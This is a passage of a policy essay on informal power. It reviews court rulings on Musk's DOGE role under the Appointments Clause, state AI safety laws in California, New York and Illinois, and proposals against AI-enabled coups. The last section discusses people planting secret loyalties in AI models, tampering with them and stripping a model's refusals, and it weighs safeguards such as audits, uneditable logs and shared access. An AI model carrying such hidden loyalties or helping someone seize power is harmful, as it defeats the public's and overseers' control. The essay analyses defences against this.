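| 18 February 2025 | Washington | Judge Tanya Chutkan refuses an emergency order but says the states' constitutional claim has "serious implications" |
| 18 March 2025 | Maryland | Judge Theodore Chuang finds that Musk and DOGE probably violated the Constitution, and limits further steps to close USAID |
| 28 March 2025 | Fourth Circuit appeals court | Suspends Chuang's order |
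| 27 May 2025 | Washington | Chutkan lets the states' case continue but removes Trump from it |
| 13 August 2025 | Maryland | Chuang lets most of the USAID workers' case continue |
| 15 December 2025 | Washington | The states drop their case |
| March 2026 | Fourth Circuit appeals court | Stops the workers' lawyers from questioning Musk under oath, by two votes to one |
| March 2026 | Washington | Chutkan lets the nonprofits' main constitutional claim continue |

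None of these rulings settles whether Musk was an officer. The states did not tell the judge why they withdrew, but the Arizona attorney general's office said that Musk had "abandoned the project", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Officials End Case Over Elon Musk's US Government Role* (2025).

In *State of New Mexico v. Musk* (2025), the government argued before Judge Chutkan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that a special government employee can never be an officer because the job is temporary. She pointed out that the statute defines such a person as an "officer or employee", and that the Supreme Court had treated a temporary independent prosecutor as an officer. She also reasoned that the leadership of DOGE could pass from Musk to someone else, so it looked like a position rather than a personal favour.

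The government argued more broadly that only formal authority counts, so Musk could not be an officer if Congress had never created his position or given it any powers. Chutkan replied that a president could then let someone act as a king without breaking the clause, as long as Congress had not created the job. "Constitutional safeguards are not so easily evaded," she wrote. Her reasoning comes close to making real authority the test, which would matter for people who gain control without a title.

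Her second ruling shows the limits of that reasoning. The government cited *Andrade v. Regnery*, a 1987 appeals case in which an official without a proper appointment planned staff cuts and a properly appointed official approved them. The appeals court found no violation because staff often design and even carry out policies for which their superiors take responsibility. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia distinguished *Andrade* because the nonprofits alleged that DOGE's leader gave agency officials orders instead of proposing plans to them.

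This distinction leaves out the adviser in Aghion and Tirole's model. He has real authority, but the minister has the final say, so the adviser is not an officer under *Andrade*. Sacks is probably in the same position, because Trump made the final decisions about the AI order.

The Fourth Circuit was more sympathetic to the government. At an early stage of the case, Judge Marvin Quattlebaum accepted that Musk had probably acted as an adviser. He wrote that "unconventional does not necessarily equal unconstitutional", according to The Hill's *Appeals court enables Musk to resume cuts at USAID*. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation also describes Musk as a "functionary" who helped Trump do his job.

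The judges may disagree more about what Musk did than about the law. Chutkan had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true because the government had asked her to dismiss the cases. Chuang and the Fourth Circuit looked at early evidence and drew different conclusions. Messages showing that Musk ordered agency heads to make cuts before Trump had decided on them would help the plaintiffs, while messages showing that Trump decided first would help the government.

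Such evidence has been hard to obtain. Chuang had allowed the workers' lawyers to question Musk, partly because he no longer worked for the government. Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026) reported that the Fourth Circuit blocked the deposition and said Chuang had been wrong to find that there was no other way to get the information. CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid to access DOGE* reported that the Supreme Court agreed in October 2026 to hear a separate dispute over a watchdog group's request for DOGE's records.

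If the nonprofits win, Chutkan could cancel policies Musk started that still harm them. But she has already ruled that she lacks the power to reverse past grant cancellations or firings of federal workers, because those disputes belong before other bodies. Someone who acts quickly can therefore change a great deal before the clause has any effect.

The clause also does little to limit extra work given to confirmed officials, such as Jay Clayton's role as AI czar. Courts have sometimes asked whether an officer's new duties are related to the existing ones. Coordinating intelligence about AI is plainly related to Clayton's existing duties, but consulting religious groups about AI is less so.

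### What state AI laws add

Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers.

| Law | Main requirements | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
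| Illinois, SB 315 | Have an independent audit every year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

California's law is the most useful against an informal controller, because such people usually need staff to carry out their wishes. It forbids AI companies from punishing certain employees who report dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or suitable managers. Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must regularly pass these reports to their officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

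If a major investor with no title persuaded managers to skip a test for biological weapons risks, the law would protect a safety researcher who reported it, and the report could name the investor. The investor would have no new duty, but the law would make their influence harder to hide.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who edits a chatbot's system prompt may fall outside it. The employee must also be reporting either a breach of SB 53 or a danger involving catastrophic risk, roughly an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A model that quietly favours one politician would be hard to fit into that definition of risk. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report something they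 reasonably believe to be illegal.

SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights from people inside and outside the company. This would cover an engineer who copied or altered a model without permission, but it would do much less about an owner who could authorise the change.

New York's register will list the large developers operating in the state and a contact for each. Ownership records can add the names of major shareholders, but even a complete list would omit a lender, a customer or a friend of the chief executive. The state would identify those people only if it also asked who can veto a release, who supplies most of the company's computing power, and who the company expects to fund it next.

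An Illinois auditor could find signs of a person's influence without knowing who that person was. If a company's rules required two approvals for a release and the file contained only one, the auditor could ask why. But if a company follows every written procedure while its directors defer to an outsider, an auditor who checks only the procedures would find nothing wrong.

All three laws put their main duties on the company. This makes sense for ordinary safety failures, because an injured person or a regulator can identify a company more easily than the individual behind a decision. But it also lets an outsider influence a decision and leave the company to pay the fine. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, a small amount for a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

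### Rules based on what a person tries to do

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson and colleagues, recommends that AI companies write clear rules against using their models to seize power and apply those rules to their own leaders. It also recommends that companies protect models from tampering, check them for secret loyalties, and avoid giving one person exclusive access to the most powerful systems. It calls on governments to require these safeguards, build the expertise to supervise AI projects, and limit how officials and armies may use AI.

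A ban on certain uses would reach someone with no title, because it depends on what the person asks for. A model trained to refuse to build a hidden loyalty into its successor should refuse the chief executive, a presidential adviser and a junior engineer alike. Nobody would need to prove who had real authority. However, anyone who can retrain the model or remove its restrictions can also remove the refusal. Such a rule needs a log that the person it restricts cannot edit, and a second person whose job does not depend on the first.

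Checking AI models for secret loyalties could in principle also catch people who hold no title, because auditors look for whoever benefits. A funder who persuaded an engineer to plant a loyalty would be as much a suspect as the chief executive. In practice, auditors usually need a particular suspect in mind to test for a loyalty, and they are less likely to think of an informal backer.

Limits on exclusive access would also help, because a single informal adviser cannot give one leader sole control of a powerful model that several companies, agencies and outside researchers can use. But wider access gives criminals and foreign spies more chances to steal or misuse the model, so a company cannot open it to everyone. It could instead give access to several bodies with different superiors, such as a court-appointed expert and a committee of Congress.

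Government oversight would reach people with informal influence only if supervisors could question them. An agency that could demand a company's documents but not interview its investors would learn what the board decided, but not that an investor had phoned beforehand. Congress could write a law letting investigators question anyone who had tried to influence a model's training, testing or release. The law would need an exception for ordinary criticism, or a journalist or campaigner who urged a company to delay a model could face an investigation.

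An AI law could draw on Britain's rule and apply to people whose instructions a company regularly follows on a few listed decisions, such as changing a model's goals or giving someone exclusive access. It could require those people to declare their interests to a regulator, and let the regulator act without waiting for the company to sue. Term limits, which Congress used after Hoover, would help little because these people may hold no office.

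None of this would have covered Sacks's call to Trump, which concerned a government order rather than a company's model. A separate rule could require White House staff to record who asked for changes to an AI order and what each person wanted. The Presidential Records Act already requires presidents to document their decisions, but outsiders have little power to enforce it.
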